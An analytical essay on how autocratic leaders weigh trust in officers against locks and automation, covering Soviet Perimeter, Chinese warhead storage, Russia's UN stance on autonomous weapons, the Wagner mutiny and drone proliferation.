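Inspections and sensors move the problem further up the chain of command. Beijing would need honest inspectors, and someone there would have to run the data centre and report the results to Xi. If the true figure was 60 per cent and Xi had already told the country that the army was ready, the head of the data centre would face the same choice as the battalion commanders but would answer to a more dangerous superior.

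## Nuclear weapons as a test of trust in people and machines

Nuclear forces provide the longest record of autocrats choosing between loyal crews and technical devices. Decades before modern AI, Soviet and Chinese leaders had to decide how many people a launch order should pass through, and what should happen if those people were dead or unwilling. Their decisions are in some ways better evidence than essays about future war, because they could have lost their countries by making a mistake.

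### Always and never

A nuclear force's weapons must always fire when the leader gives a valid order and never fire without one. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, call this the "always-never dilemma" and cite the political scientist Scott Sagan's view that meeting both requirements is effectively impossible. Specialists call measures that make sure the weapons fire on command "positive control" and measures that prevent any other launch "negative control".

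A ruler who fears disloyal officers will want more negative control, meaning safeguards against unauthorized use. He can require several people to agree, lock the weapons with codes or store the warheads away from the missiles. Fear of a first strike pushes him to loosen these safeguards. An American missile could reach the Soviet Union in about half an hour and kill the leaders before they had given an order, so each added safeguard made it more likely that the Soviet Union would fail to retaliate.

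Suppose each officer has a 0.1 per cent chance of being willing to launch without an order, and a 5 per cent chance of refusing a valid one. If a launch needs only one officer, these are also the chances of an unauthorised launch and of a valid order failing. If it needs two officers, who decide independently, the chance of an unauthorised launch falls to one in a million (0.001²), but the chance that a valid order fails rises to 9.75 per cent (1 − 0.95²). With four officers, the chance that a valid order fails is about 18.5 per cent.

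An officer can disobey by launching nuclear weapons without orders or by refusing an order to launch them. Locks on the weapons can stop an unauthorized launch, but to guard against refusal, the ruler needs a way to launch without the officer.

### Soviet custody and locks

Western histories commonly report that in the early Cold War the KGB, the Soviet security service, held nuclear warheads apart from the military units that would have fired them. A rebellious missile commander would therefore have needed accomplices in a rival organisation, much as a mutinous brigade commander in the PLA has to win over his commissar. The arrangement would also have slowed an authorised launch, because the guards had to hand over the warheads first.

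Blocking devices let the military keep warheads on missiles without trusting every crew. According to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), the General Staff, the highest military body, held "unlock" codes that lower-ranking commanders needed to launch. Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details.

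Russia also manages its missiles from one place. The central command post of its missile force directs all the forces on duty from a bunker 30 metres underground near Moscow (Institute for Security and Technology, 2020). Four identical shifts take turns there.

Codes and central control protected the leadership from a rogue colonel, but not from the most senior generals. Blair points out that the Russian and American militaries each held all the codes they needed to order an all-out strike, although many people believed they could not physically launch an attack without codes from their presidents. The danger was plausible in Moscow, where the defence minister joined a coup against the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in August 1991.

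### What Perimeter automated

The codes created a new weakness, because an American strike that destroyed the General Staff might also destroy the means of unlocking the missiles. In the 1970s Soviet engineers devised a system to prevent this. Its name was Perimeter, though it is better known as the Dead Hand. In Blair's account it worked as follows:

1. In a crisis, the General Staff switched the system on by sending a message to a special radio station near Moscow. The message contained part of the unlock codes.
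2. Instruments at the station watched for a break in communications with the General Staff and for nuclear explosions nearby.
3. If they registered both, the station put together a launch order, complete with unlock codes, and transmitted it through a buried antenna to sites up to 600 miles away.
4. Communications rockets at those sites recorded the order and launched themselves on paths that crossed the Soviet missile fields.
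5. During their 30-minute flight, the rockets sent signals that fired the nuclear missiles directly, without any help from local crews.

The Soviets rehearsed this on 13 November 1984. A simulated war room in Leningrad sent the first message, and the radio station relayed the order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and signalled to a missile there, which left its silo and flew to a test area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked two launches 40 minutes apart and at first saw nothing unusual in them.

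Accounts differ on what people did between the second step and the fourth. Blair mentions only a small team at the radio station that carried out "certain mechanical procedures". Horowitz and colleagues, who draw on interviews with former Soviet officers, describe a larger role, in which the system waited between 15 minutes and an hour for an order to halt. If none came, it passed the authority to launch to duty officers in a bunker, who had to decide whether to launch the rockets. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, says three officers were on duty. The journalist Nicholas Thompson's 2009 account, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation summarises it, describes a single man with a launch button. A few former officials said that the Soviet Union had never put such a system into service.

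Perimeter is most safely described as semi-automatic. It automated the detection of an attack, the transfer of authority and the delivery of the order, and it could fire missiles whose crews were dead. People had to switch it on, and a few people in a bunker would probably have made the final decision to launch. RAND describes it as allowing a launch without real-time commands from national leaders, which is consistent with a duty officer in a bunker making that decision.

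Perimeter also guarded against surviving crews refusing to launch. According to Kirkus Reviews, David Hoffman's history of the system reports that Soviet commanders worried about operators having pangs of conscience and pushed for a design run by computer. If the version with duty officers is right, the leadership no longer needed the consent of crews in missile fields across four Soviet republics, but it still needed that of a handful of officers, whom it could choose with great care.

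The Soviet leadership did not tell the Americans about Perimeter, which is odd if its purpose was to deter them. Horowitz and colleagues cite former officers who said the system was meant to influence the Soviet leaders themselves. A leader who receives an unclear warning of attack may feel that he has to launch at once or lose his missiles. If he knows that retaliation will follow even after his death, he can wait to see whether the warning is false. On this account, the Soviets automated retaliation to give their leaders more time to decide whether to launch.

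### The officer who doubted the computer

False warnings were a danger. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported, with its highest level of confidence, that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had "a funny feeling" in his gut and put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. He correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

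Petrov used the kind of personal judgement that commanders feared in their launch crews, though he did not refuse an order. A ruler would want an officer like him monitoring attack warnings but might not want him on a launch crew. It is hard to recruit and train people for both roles, particularly in an army that rewards obedience.

The KGB had meanwhile built a computer program, VRYAN, to compare Soviet and American strength. It was supposed to warn the leaders when only a pre-emptive nuclear strike could stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Horowitz and colleagues report that intelligence officers tended to feed it information that fitted what the leaders already believed about American intentions. The program's results then made the leaders more afraid. During a NATO exercise in 1983, Moscow reportedly put some forces on higher readiness because it thought the exercise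 might be cover for an attack. This is an early case of the problem Jaehwan Lim sees in Chinese military AI, although the Soviet officers were distorting reports about the enemy rather than about their own units.

### China's separated warheads

China has relied on the simpler precaution of keeping its warheads away from its missiles. Cunningham (2024) traces the priorities of China's nuclear command system to 1967. China wanted strict control over its weapons and the ability to absorb a nuclear attack before retaliating. Chinese leaders chose strict control when it conflicted with making the missile force more likely to survive.

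*China's Centralized Warhead Storage* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) quotes a paper by Mark Stokes, an American researcher, who described a separate peacetime system for handling China's nuclear warheads under the strict control of the Central Military Commission. Stokes attributed this special treatment to the warheads' political significance and the possible consequences of an accident or unauthorised use.

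China now has about 620 warheads and still keeps nearly all of them apart from their launchers, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). Submarines may be an exception. Some American officials have told Kristensen and colleagues that Chinese submarines carry warheads on patrol, but nobody has confirmed this. Most of the warheads are in a central store in the Qinling mountains and in regional stores. Special units at each missile base guard, manage and transport them, and other regiments may move them to the missile brigades by road and rail.

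A mutinous brigade commander would therefore have missiles but no warheads. To get them, he would need help from the storage unit and probably the transport regiment. A convoy leaving the store without orders would also be hard to hide.

In April 2026 the Chinese government told a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that its nuclear command was highly centralised, and that its forces raise their alert level only on the CMC's order. Outside analysts describe six stages, beginning with the day-to-day condition. The missile bases then go through three classes of preparation, during which they tighten security and reach maximum readiness. At the highest class, designated base commanders gain the authority to launch, but only once they receive formal orders. A preparatory order then sets the exact timing, and a final order from the CMC authorises the launch.

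The Party also controls the people in this chain. The Rocket Force has political commissars and Party committees like the rest of the PLA, and the Party can screen missile crews using the personnel files that political officers keep. Little is public about any extra screening for those who handle warheads. When the Rocket Force's commander and commissar were purged in 2023, Xi's leadership replaced them with men from the navy and the air force. Outsiders know less about missiles but have fewer personal ties within the force.

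Technical locks are the least documented part of the arrangement. Open sources do not establish whether a Chinese warhead needs a code from the CMC before it will explode. Richter and Tom (2026) report in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* that an official at the Rocket Force's equipment research academy won praise for eliminating security measures that slowed command. This suggests that the force once had such measures and that someone in authority cared more about speed, but it doesn't reveal what the measures were. The question matters less while the warheads stay in storage, because keeping them at a distance also helps prevent unauthorized use.

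### What higher alert would change

That protection is weakest when the missiles are ready to fire. China has built 320 silos for solid-fuel missiles, which can launch quickly, and the Pentagon thinks more than 100 of the silos now hold missiles. China is developing what the PLA calls an "early warning counterstrike", in which it would detect an incoming attack and launch before the enemy's warheads landed. That would leave no time to fetch a warhead from the mountains. Xi would have to let crews keep armed missiles, and then depend on the crews' loyalty or on locks.

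Kristensen and colleagues think the purges make it unlikely that Xi would hand warheads to the military under normal circumstances. They also doubt he needs to. A nuclear attack would probably follow weeks of tension, leaving time to fit the warheads. Also, no enemy could be sure of destroying every launcher hidden in China's mountain tunnels. On this view, China could keep its warheads in storage in peacetime even with the new silos.

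The Rocket Force's training shows a similar tension. In an exercise in November 2021, a battalion learned that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. The usual procedure was to evacuate, but the commander ordered an immediate launch. It isn't clear whether the battalion had a nuclear role. The force also trains soldiers to do each other's jobs, so that the driver of a launch vehicle can fire its missile if the specialists are dead. This makes retaliation after an attack more certain, but it also means that a plotter would need help from fewer specialists.

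A faster force also depends more on its sensors. The United States requires two different kinds of sensor, usually satellites and radar, to confirm an attack before it retaliates. As with two launch officers, requiring both to agree makes false alarms much rarer but missed attacks more likely. Richter and Tom think China probably lacks such a rule, although it has both kinds of sensor.

Chinese specialists seem more worried about missed attacks. In a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical texts on AI, which Richter and Tom cite, Lora Saalman found that the writers were mainly looking for ways to avoid missing an attack. Many Chinese researchers now want to use AI to combine data from several sensors into one assessment. This could reduce errors from any single sensor, but an officer in Petrov's position who received only the assessment couldn't tell whether the satellites and the radar agreed,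 and so would have fewer grounds to doubt it.

### The Xi–Biden statement and the Chinese debate

On 16 November 2024 Xi and President Biden "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. They also called for care in developing military AI. The commitment covers only the decision, so the steps before and after it could still be automated. Software could detect an attack, estimate how certain it was and transmit the order to the missiles. France, Britain and the United States have endorsed a broader principle requiring human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions.

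Perimeter would arguably have complied with the Xi–Biden wording if its duty officers really had a choice. Like China's wider pledges, the statement does not specify which human decides. But PLA rules already reserve such decisions for Xi, and he probably would not want to share them with a computer. That makes the promise easier to believe, but it also means China gave up very little by making it.

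*China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, May 2026) reviews what Chinese analysts have written about AI and nuclear command. These analysts still have fairly low trust in AI, and they stress human intervention. They name four risks, largely familiar from the PLA's own press: errors that nobody can explain, miscalculation under time pressure, escalation caused by compromised data, and the dangers of autonomous weapons.

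The analysts expect AI to affect conventional weapons more than nuclear ones. They seem to worry most that American AI could find China's mobile launchers and submarines, which conventional missiles might then destroy. They still tend to think nuclear deterrence will hold, because states can harden, hide and duplicate their forces.

Much of the Chinese literature is about the United States and Russia, and Yuan finds little public information about how far China has brought AI into its own nuclear command. Beijing has declined to sign international declarations on military AI, which some analysts take to mean that it wants to keep its options open. The review is therefore good evidence of what Chinese specialists consider respectable to argue, but weaker evidence of what the Rocket Force is building. None of the four risks involves a disloyal officer, though an analyst who considered that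 risk might not be able to publish it.

The available evidence suggests that China does not have a Dead Hand of its own. In 2021 a writer in the PLA Daily used false alarms from 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated nuclear retaliation. Richter and Tom consider such a system unlikely and cite this article and the Xi–Biden statement as signs that China sees the danger.

### Would an insecure regime automate?

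Horowitz and colleagues give two reasons why some governments might find nuclear automation attractive, and either can apply without the other. A country that doubts its weapons would survive a first strike has more to gain from faster or more automatic retaliation, so it may accept a higher risk of accidents. A regime that fears a coup or interference by its military elite might automate its nuclear forces so that "a small number of trusted agents can maintain control".

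The Soviet record supports the first reason, since Soviet leaders built Perimeter because they feared a strike that would kill them and paralyse their forces. The record offers less support for the second. Perimeter did reduce the number of people whose cooperation mattered, but it favoured the General Staff, who switched it on. A leader afraid of a military coup would not obviously want to give the top generals a faster way to use the whole arsenal.

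A comparison with the United States supports the second argument better. American presidents faced the same danger of sudden death, and according to Blair they gave senior commanders advance authority to retaliate if communications failed and nuclear weapons were exploding on American soil. These arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. The Americans therefore passed the decision to officers, while the Soviets passed much of it to a machine, as one would expect if autocrats trust their officers less. But this compares only two countries, and the Soviets may have had other reasons, such as a preference for central planning.

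Democracies can also be tempted to automate their nuclear response. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes a 2019 article in which two American writers, Lowther and McGiffin, argued that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI. They wanted to keep the American deterrent credible, and their argument had nothing to do with disloyal officers.

China fits neither reason well so far. For decades its arsenal was small and vulnerable to a first strike, and its ruler has purged the leaders of the force that operates most of its nuclear weapons. Both facts should have made China an early adopter of automatic launch, but it kept its warheads in storage and accepted that retaliation would be slow. It could do so because it needed only a few missiles to survive a first strike, and a leader content to retaliate hours or days later has less use for a Dead Hand.

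The argument is stronger if "automation" includes locks. A ruler who fears a coup has good reason to want a device that makes every missile useless without his code. He has much less reason to want one that can launch missiles without him, because anyone who seized it would control the arsenal. Loading the new silos with warheads would be a test for China, since Xi would have to choose between trusting crews, installing locks he could rely on, and leaving the missiles unarmed until a crisis.

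| Device | Main fear it answered | Whom the leaders still had to trust |
|---|---|---|
| KGB custody of warheads | Officers launching without orders | The KGB |
| Soviet unlock codes and central launch control | Lower ranks launching without orders | The General Staff |
| Perimeter | A first strike that killed the leaders, and to some extent crews refusing to fire | The General Staff and a few duty officers |
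| Separate storage of Chinese warheads | Officers launching without orders | Storage and transport units |
| China's early warning counterstrike | A first strike that destroyed the missiles | Launch crews, sensor operators and programmers |

Soviet and Chinese leaders were quick to use devices and guards that stopped their officers from launching nuclear weapons. Letting a machine help launch them was a much bigger step, and the Soviets took it mainly because they feared no one would be left alive to give the order.

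## Russia and other autocracies compared with China

Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, also admires Stanislav Petrov, the officer who doubted a computer's false warning in 1983. He retold the story on 1 October 2026 at the annual Valdai meeting of foreign policy specialists. Putin argued that a machine would have treated the same data as grounds for striking back, according to Vesti.ru, the website of a state news channel. He said people have intuition and can find unusual solutions that sometimes turn out to be the only right ones.

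The PLA Daily makes a similar case for human commanders. But in its detailed statements on military AI, Russia allows machines considerable freedom and expresses less confidence in human judgement.

### What Russian officials say about human control

Putin's other remarks in 2026 were general enough to be compatible with almost any degree of autonomy for military AI. In September he said that Russia would keep building AI into its weapons programmes, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti. At Valdai he called the limits on AI in war a question of humanity's survival, Life.ru reported. On 5 December he said that Russia's forces were using AI in commanding troops, according to RIA Novosti.

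In a 2024 paper to the United Nations on autonomous weapons, Russia called human control an important constraint but said that each state should decide what form it takes. It said that states can ensure control "by means other than direct control", including limits on the types of target and on an operation's area and duration, as well as testing, operator training and checks on how factories make the parts. By this standard, an officer could keep control of a drone by giving it a list of targets and a time limit and letting it choose when to fire.

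In that paper and in a 2025 one on military AI in general, Russia said that either a human operator or "the upper-level control system" should be able to intervene and switch a weapon off. The upper-level system could be another machine or a headquarters. A headquarters would suit a ruler who worries about the operator, because someone higher up could stop the weapon. In June 2026, Russia (2026) listed the ability to intervene as only one of several possible methods of control. This may be a weaker commitment or just a shorter summary.

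Russia holds the official who assigns the mission and orders the weapon's use responsible for the result. This resembles the PLA Daily's argument from responsibility and leaves just as much room for autonomy. Russia also holds developers and manufacturers responsible for their own decisions. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October that Russia consistently stresses the human role and the responsibility of individuals and states.

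In the 2024 and 2025 papers, Russia claims that autonomous weapons can reduce violations of the law of war that result from an operator's errors, mental or physical state, or "moral, religious, ethical attitudes". China's pledges contain no close counterpart to this argument. Some attitudes, such as hatred of another religion, do lead to war crimes. But moral and religious attitudes can also make soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd, and a machine without them would not refuse. Russia does not draw this conclusion, and the passage is about protecting civilians, but it still treats the operator's conscience as a possible cause of violations.

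Putin's praise of Petrov doesn't necessarily contradict this, because Petrov doubted the data and did not refuse to act on moral grounds.

### Russia's military writers

Russian military writing on autonomy is harder to summarise than Chinese writing, because there seems to be no Russian equivalent of Lim's count of newspaper articles. Two examples show a range of views. In 2013 General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, predicted that armies might soon have fully robotic units able to fight on their own. Buravlev and Vetoshkin (2024) concluded in the journal *Armament and Economics* that AI cannot replace human intellect, because human intellect also has spiritual, moral and ethical sides that determine a person's behaviour.

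Buravlev and Vetoshkin treat morality as something machines lack, while Russia's diplomats treat it as a possible source of error. Two examples are too few to show which view is more common in the Russian army. Neither supports a Russian version of the substitution thesis, since Gerasimov was forecasting how technology would develop and did not present robots as a solution to disloyalty among officers.

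### Russia at the United Nations

China supports a ban on using autonomous weapons, which it defines very narrowly, while Russia opposes any new ban. Russia's definition of autonomous weapons covers a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that carries out missions without any operator involvement. The definition excludes ordnance, so a drone that destroys a radar by diving into it, which is arguably a munition, might not count as an autonomous weapon.

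In a June 2026 paper, Russia also objected to discussing whether military AI is reliable, explainable and traceable, arguing that these categories are subjective and have no legal meaning. But the same paper lists greater reliability as a method of human control. Russia apparently wants reliable weapons but doesn't want other governments to judge their reliability.

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. More than 100 states had been pushing for new law, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the text shrank during the last night. Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept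 "negotiations" of any kind. By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press gives a similar account in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Governments agreed to work on a possible accord until 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Activists blamed the United States as well as Russia. Autocracies are therefore not alone in wanting to keep autonomous weapons legal, and Russia's position at the UN is weak evidence of whether Putin trusts his soldiers.

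Russia's conduct in Ukraine also shows that human control over a weapon can guarantee little. Many of Russia's short-range drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which the enemy can't jam, so the operator can steer the drone or abort the attack until the last moment. As Gerald Mako points out in the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Russian forces have deliberately hunted civilians with such drones. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, 120 per cent more casualties than in 2024. The cable gives the operator close control over the drone, but neither a court nor the Kremlin can intervene through it.

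### The Wagner mutiny

The Kremlin has recent reason to fear that armed men will stop obeying it. In June 2023 the defence ministry ordered volunteer formations to sign contracts with it by 1 July. Yevgeny Prigozhin, who ran the mercenary company Wagner, refused, and on 23 June he turned his troops against the ministry's leaders. Wagner's troops occupied the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and drove towards Moscow, shooting down several military aircraft on the way. Prigozhin stopped the march on 24 June after the president of Belarus brokered a deal. He died in a plane crash two months later.

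Wagner's column met little resistance on the ground, and the soldiers who let it pass may have worried Putin as much as the mutineers did. Some of these soldiers may have sympathised with Prigozhin, and others may have had no orders or been waiting to see who won. Armed drones under Moscow's direct control could have attacked the column without anyone having to persuade Russian soldiers to shoot at other Russians. But the Russian state had armed Wagner generously, and if it had supplied drones that worked for whoever held the controls, Prigozhin would have had them too.

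This link between the mutiny and automation is an inference. Russia's three UN papers, all written after the mutiny, do not mention it, and neither does Mako. The 2024 and 2025 papers recommend protecting autonomous weapons against unauthorised access and keeping them away from "non-state actors". Wagner could fit that description, although Russia's diplomats were more likely thinking of terrorists.

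Putin relied on people and institutions to respond to the Wagner mutiny. Wagner handed its heavy weapons to the defence ministry, and many of its fighters signed contracts with the state. Putin also moved to strengthen a rival force, an ordinary coup-proofing measure that needed no AI. Within days of the mutiny, Viktor Zolotov announced that the National Guard, an internal force that he commands and that answers directly to Putin, would receive tanks.

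### Bringing drone units under the ministry

Many Russian drone units began informally. Early in the full-scale war against Ukraine, volunteers and charities paid for commercial drones, and enthusiasts taught each other to fly them. Such units could be very effective, but they depended on their own donors and on the tolerance of local commanders. The defence ministry later extended its control over drone units.

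In September 2024 two well-known drone operators, who went by Ernest and Goodwin, died in an infantry assault. They had recorded a video accusing their commander of breaking up their drone unit and sending its members to fight as infantry. Their deaths caused an outcry among pro-war bloggers, and the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, ordered an inquiry.

By then the ministry had already created Rubicon, a central organisation that trains drone crews, develops tactics and sends its own units to the front. In December 2024 Belousov announced a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, and in November 2025 one of its senior officers said it now existed.

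These measures are weak evidence that Putin fears a mutiny by drone operators. They resemble the contracts that Prigozhin refused, since both brought armed groups with their own money and leaders under the ministry. But central command also makes it easier to train crews, buy compatible equipment and spread tactics that work. Ukraine, a democracy, founded its Unmanned Systems Forces in 2024, before Russia founded its own.

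Russia's creation of a new drone branch could make a coup easier by giving one general a large share of the country's drones. A ruler who mainly feared his generals would hesitate to do that, and might prefer to divide the drones among the army, the National Guard and the security services. How Russia divides its most autonomous weapons among these forces would be better evidence of what Putin fears than the creation of the branch is.

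### Iran, North Korea and the Gulf monarchies

Iran has prepared for the loss of its leaders by relying on lower-level commanders. In 2008 the Revolutionary Guards reorganised their ground forces into provincial commands that could keep fighting if an attack cut them off from Tehran. Iranian officers call this a "mosaic" defence. For it to work, local commanders need some authority to fire without asking permission, though the exact limits of that authority are not public.

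This is almost the opposite of the Chairman Responsibility System. It also differs from Perimeter, the partly automated system the Soviet Union built in response to the same fear. The Guards can probably risk delegating because the regime created them to defend the revolution and considers them more loyal than the regular army. Iran has published little about controlling AI. Its best-known attack drones mostly fly to coordinates that a crew enters before launch, so giving a local commander a stock of them delegates the decision to the commander, not to the drone.

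North Korea's law on nuclear forces, adopted in September 2022, gives Kim Jong Un sole command. It also provides that if an attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. "Automatically" could refer to a system like Dead Hand, or it may only mean that officers have standing orders. Those officers would have to be willing to start a nuclear war after Kim's death, when he could no longer reward or punish them. He would therefore have a strong motive to replace them with an automated system. There is no public evidence that he has done so, and North Korea would have reason to exaggerate how certain its retaliation is.

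North Korean state media reported in September 2025 that Kim had also told his engineers to prioritize AI for drones. This shows his interest in the technology but not how he would keep the drones under control.

There is even less evidence about the Gulf monarchies. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have used armed drones in Yemen and Libya (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, 2020). But strikes abroad are poor evidence of how a royal family would guard against its own officers, and neither government has publicly explained who could override a drone's commander.

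### Do autocracies buy more armed drones?

If autocrats want machines because they distrust soldiers, a comparison of many countries might show that autocracies are keener than other states to acquire armed drones. In December 2015 the US deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, predicted that authoritarian regimes that saw people as the weak link would "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions".

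Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016), in *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think*, quote Work and apply the idea to ordinary remote-controlled drones. They argue that a ruler whose troops might refuse to fire on a crowd would have fewer people to persuade if he used drones, and that the crews could work from a few central bases, watched by the regime's most loyal supporters.

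In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) used what they describe as the first systematic data set on the spread of drones to compare countries by political system, the threats they faced and their technological capacity. Both autocracies and democracies were more likely to develop armed drones than mixed regimes, which combine features of the two. Countries with territorial disputes or a terrorism problem were more likely to seek drones, and technological capacity strongly predicted which countries obtained the most sophisticated ones.

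Fuhrmann and Horowitz suggest that democracies and autocracies have different incentives. The handbook chapter *Drone Proliferation in the Twenty-first Century* points out that drones remove the risk to pilots, which matters especially to democracies, and could significantly affect domestic control in authoritarian states. These explanations are reasonable, but a statistical link between regime type and drones can't confirm them. Autocrats may also want to protect their pilots, who are expensive to train.

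*Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) tracked countries from 1994 to 2019. Until 2010, regime type had no significant effect on whether a country pursued or obtained armed drones. From 2011, non-democracies were significantly more likely than democracies to do both. The study attributes the change to China, which began exporting armed drones and made them easier to get, especially for non-democracies.

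The two results may be compatible, because non-democracies presumably include mixed regimes as well as autocracies. Suppose 20 per cent of democracies, 20 per cent of autocracies and 5 per cent of mixed regimes had armed drones. If there were as many mixed regimes as autocracies, the figure for all non-democracies would be 12.5 per cent, which would understate the autocracies' interest. The studies also cover different periods and may measure different things.

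China's role weakens the case that distrust drives these purchases. Autocrats gained a willing supplier of drones in 2011, but they did not suddenly begin to distrust their soldiers that year. Distrust may still have made them want drones for years before anyone would sell them. The study found that a desire for status also made a country more likely to pursue armed drones, and a ruler can buy drones for status without distrusting his soldiers.

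A study that ended in 2019 may not describe today's buyers, because the market has changed again since then. Turkey is now the main exporter of large armed drones, and 24 countries have obtained their first ones from it since the start of 2021, according to Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026). China's exports have declined, and the Netherlands, Spain and Italy have armed drones bought from the United States, according to the same organisation's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025).

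### Why a drone purchase is weak evidence of distrust

Even a ruler with perfectly loyal troops would have many reasons to buy drones. Sauer and Schörnig (2012) write in *Killer drones* that, from the military's perspective, machines do not tire, need no training and keep soldiers away from danger. Most armed drones also still need pilots, mechanics and intelligence officers, any of whom might be disloyal.

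Drone strikes at home are only slightly better evidence. Drone Wars UK found that 15 countries had carried out strikes with large armed drones inside their own borders, more than had struck targets in other states. This fits the idea that drones are useful for repression, but Turkey, Nigeria and Iraq, for example, have used theirs against armed groups such as Islamic State. Governments can usually find soldiers willing to fight such groups. Soldiers are more likely to refuse when the targets are unarmed protesters.

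Comparing autocrats with each other would give better evidence. If distrust of the army leads rulers to buy drones, those who have survived a coup attempt should buy more than rulers with more reliable armies but the same wealth, foreign threats and suppliers. They should also give the drones to a presidential guard or secret police force instead of the regular army. Iran partly fits the second prediction. The Revolutionary Guards operate many of its drones, but they also control most of its missiles, and the regular army has its own drones.

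### Party, president or royal family

China has the clearest rule about who should control AI-enabled forces, because authority belongs to an office, the chairmanship of the Central Military Commission. The control codes could pass to a new chairman along with the office, provided that the Party and the outgoing chairman agreed on the successor.

Russia has no ruling party that commands its army. The defence ministry revived a directorate for political work in 2018, but its officers do not share command as Chinese commissars do. The constitution makes the president commander-in-chief, and Putin relies on security services that watch the armed forces and each other. He could give one of these services a way to override the army's drones. That would protect him against another mutiny like Prigozhin's, but it might make the head of that service the most dangerous man in Russia. If Putin died,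 the prime minister would become acting president under the constitution and would need his cooperation to take control of the drones.

North Korea has a ruling party, but the Kim family has led it for three generations, and the country's nuclear law concentrates command in one man. An AI system that took orders only from Kim would be very hard for a general to take over. It would also be useless to his chosen heir unless Kim shared access beforehand, which would give the heir the means to replace him early.

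In a monarchy, a ruler's most dangerous rivals may be his relatives. Saudi Arabia's National Guard is separate from the army, and King Abdullah and then his son Miteb commanded it for decades. In November 2017 King Salman dismissed Miteb, removing a potential rival to his own son, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. The king would presumably also give control of automated forces to a trusted prince, and would have to worry that the prince he chose could become a rival.

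The Gulf monarchies also buy many of their drones abroad, so foreign engineers may write the software and supply the updates. These engineers can't claim the throne, but they answer to companies and governments with their own interests. A king could ask the manufacturer for a secret override to use against his own officers, but he would struggle to check that the manufacturer had not kept one for itself.
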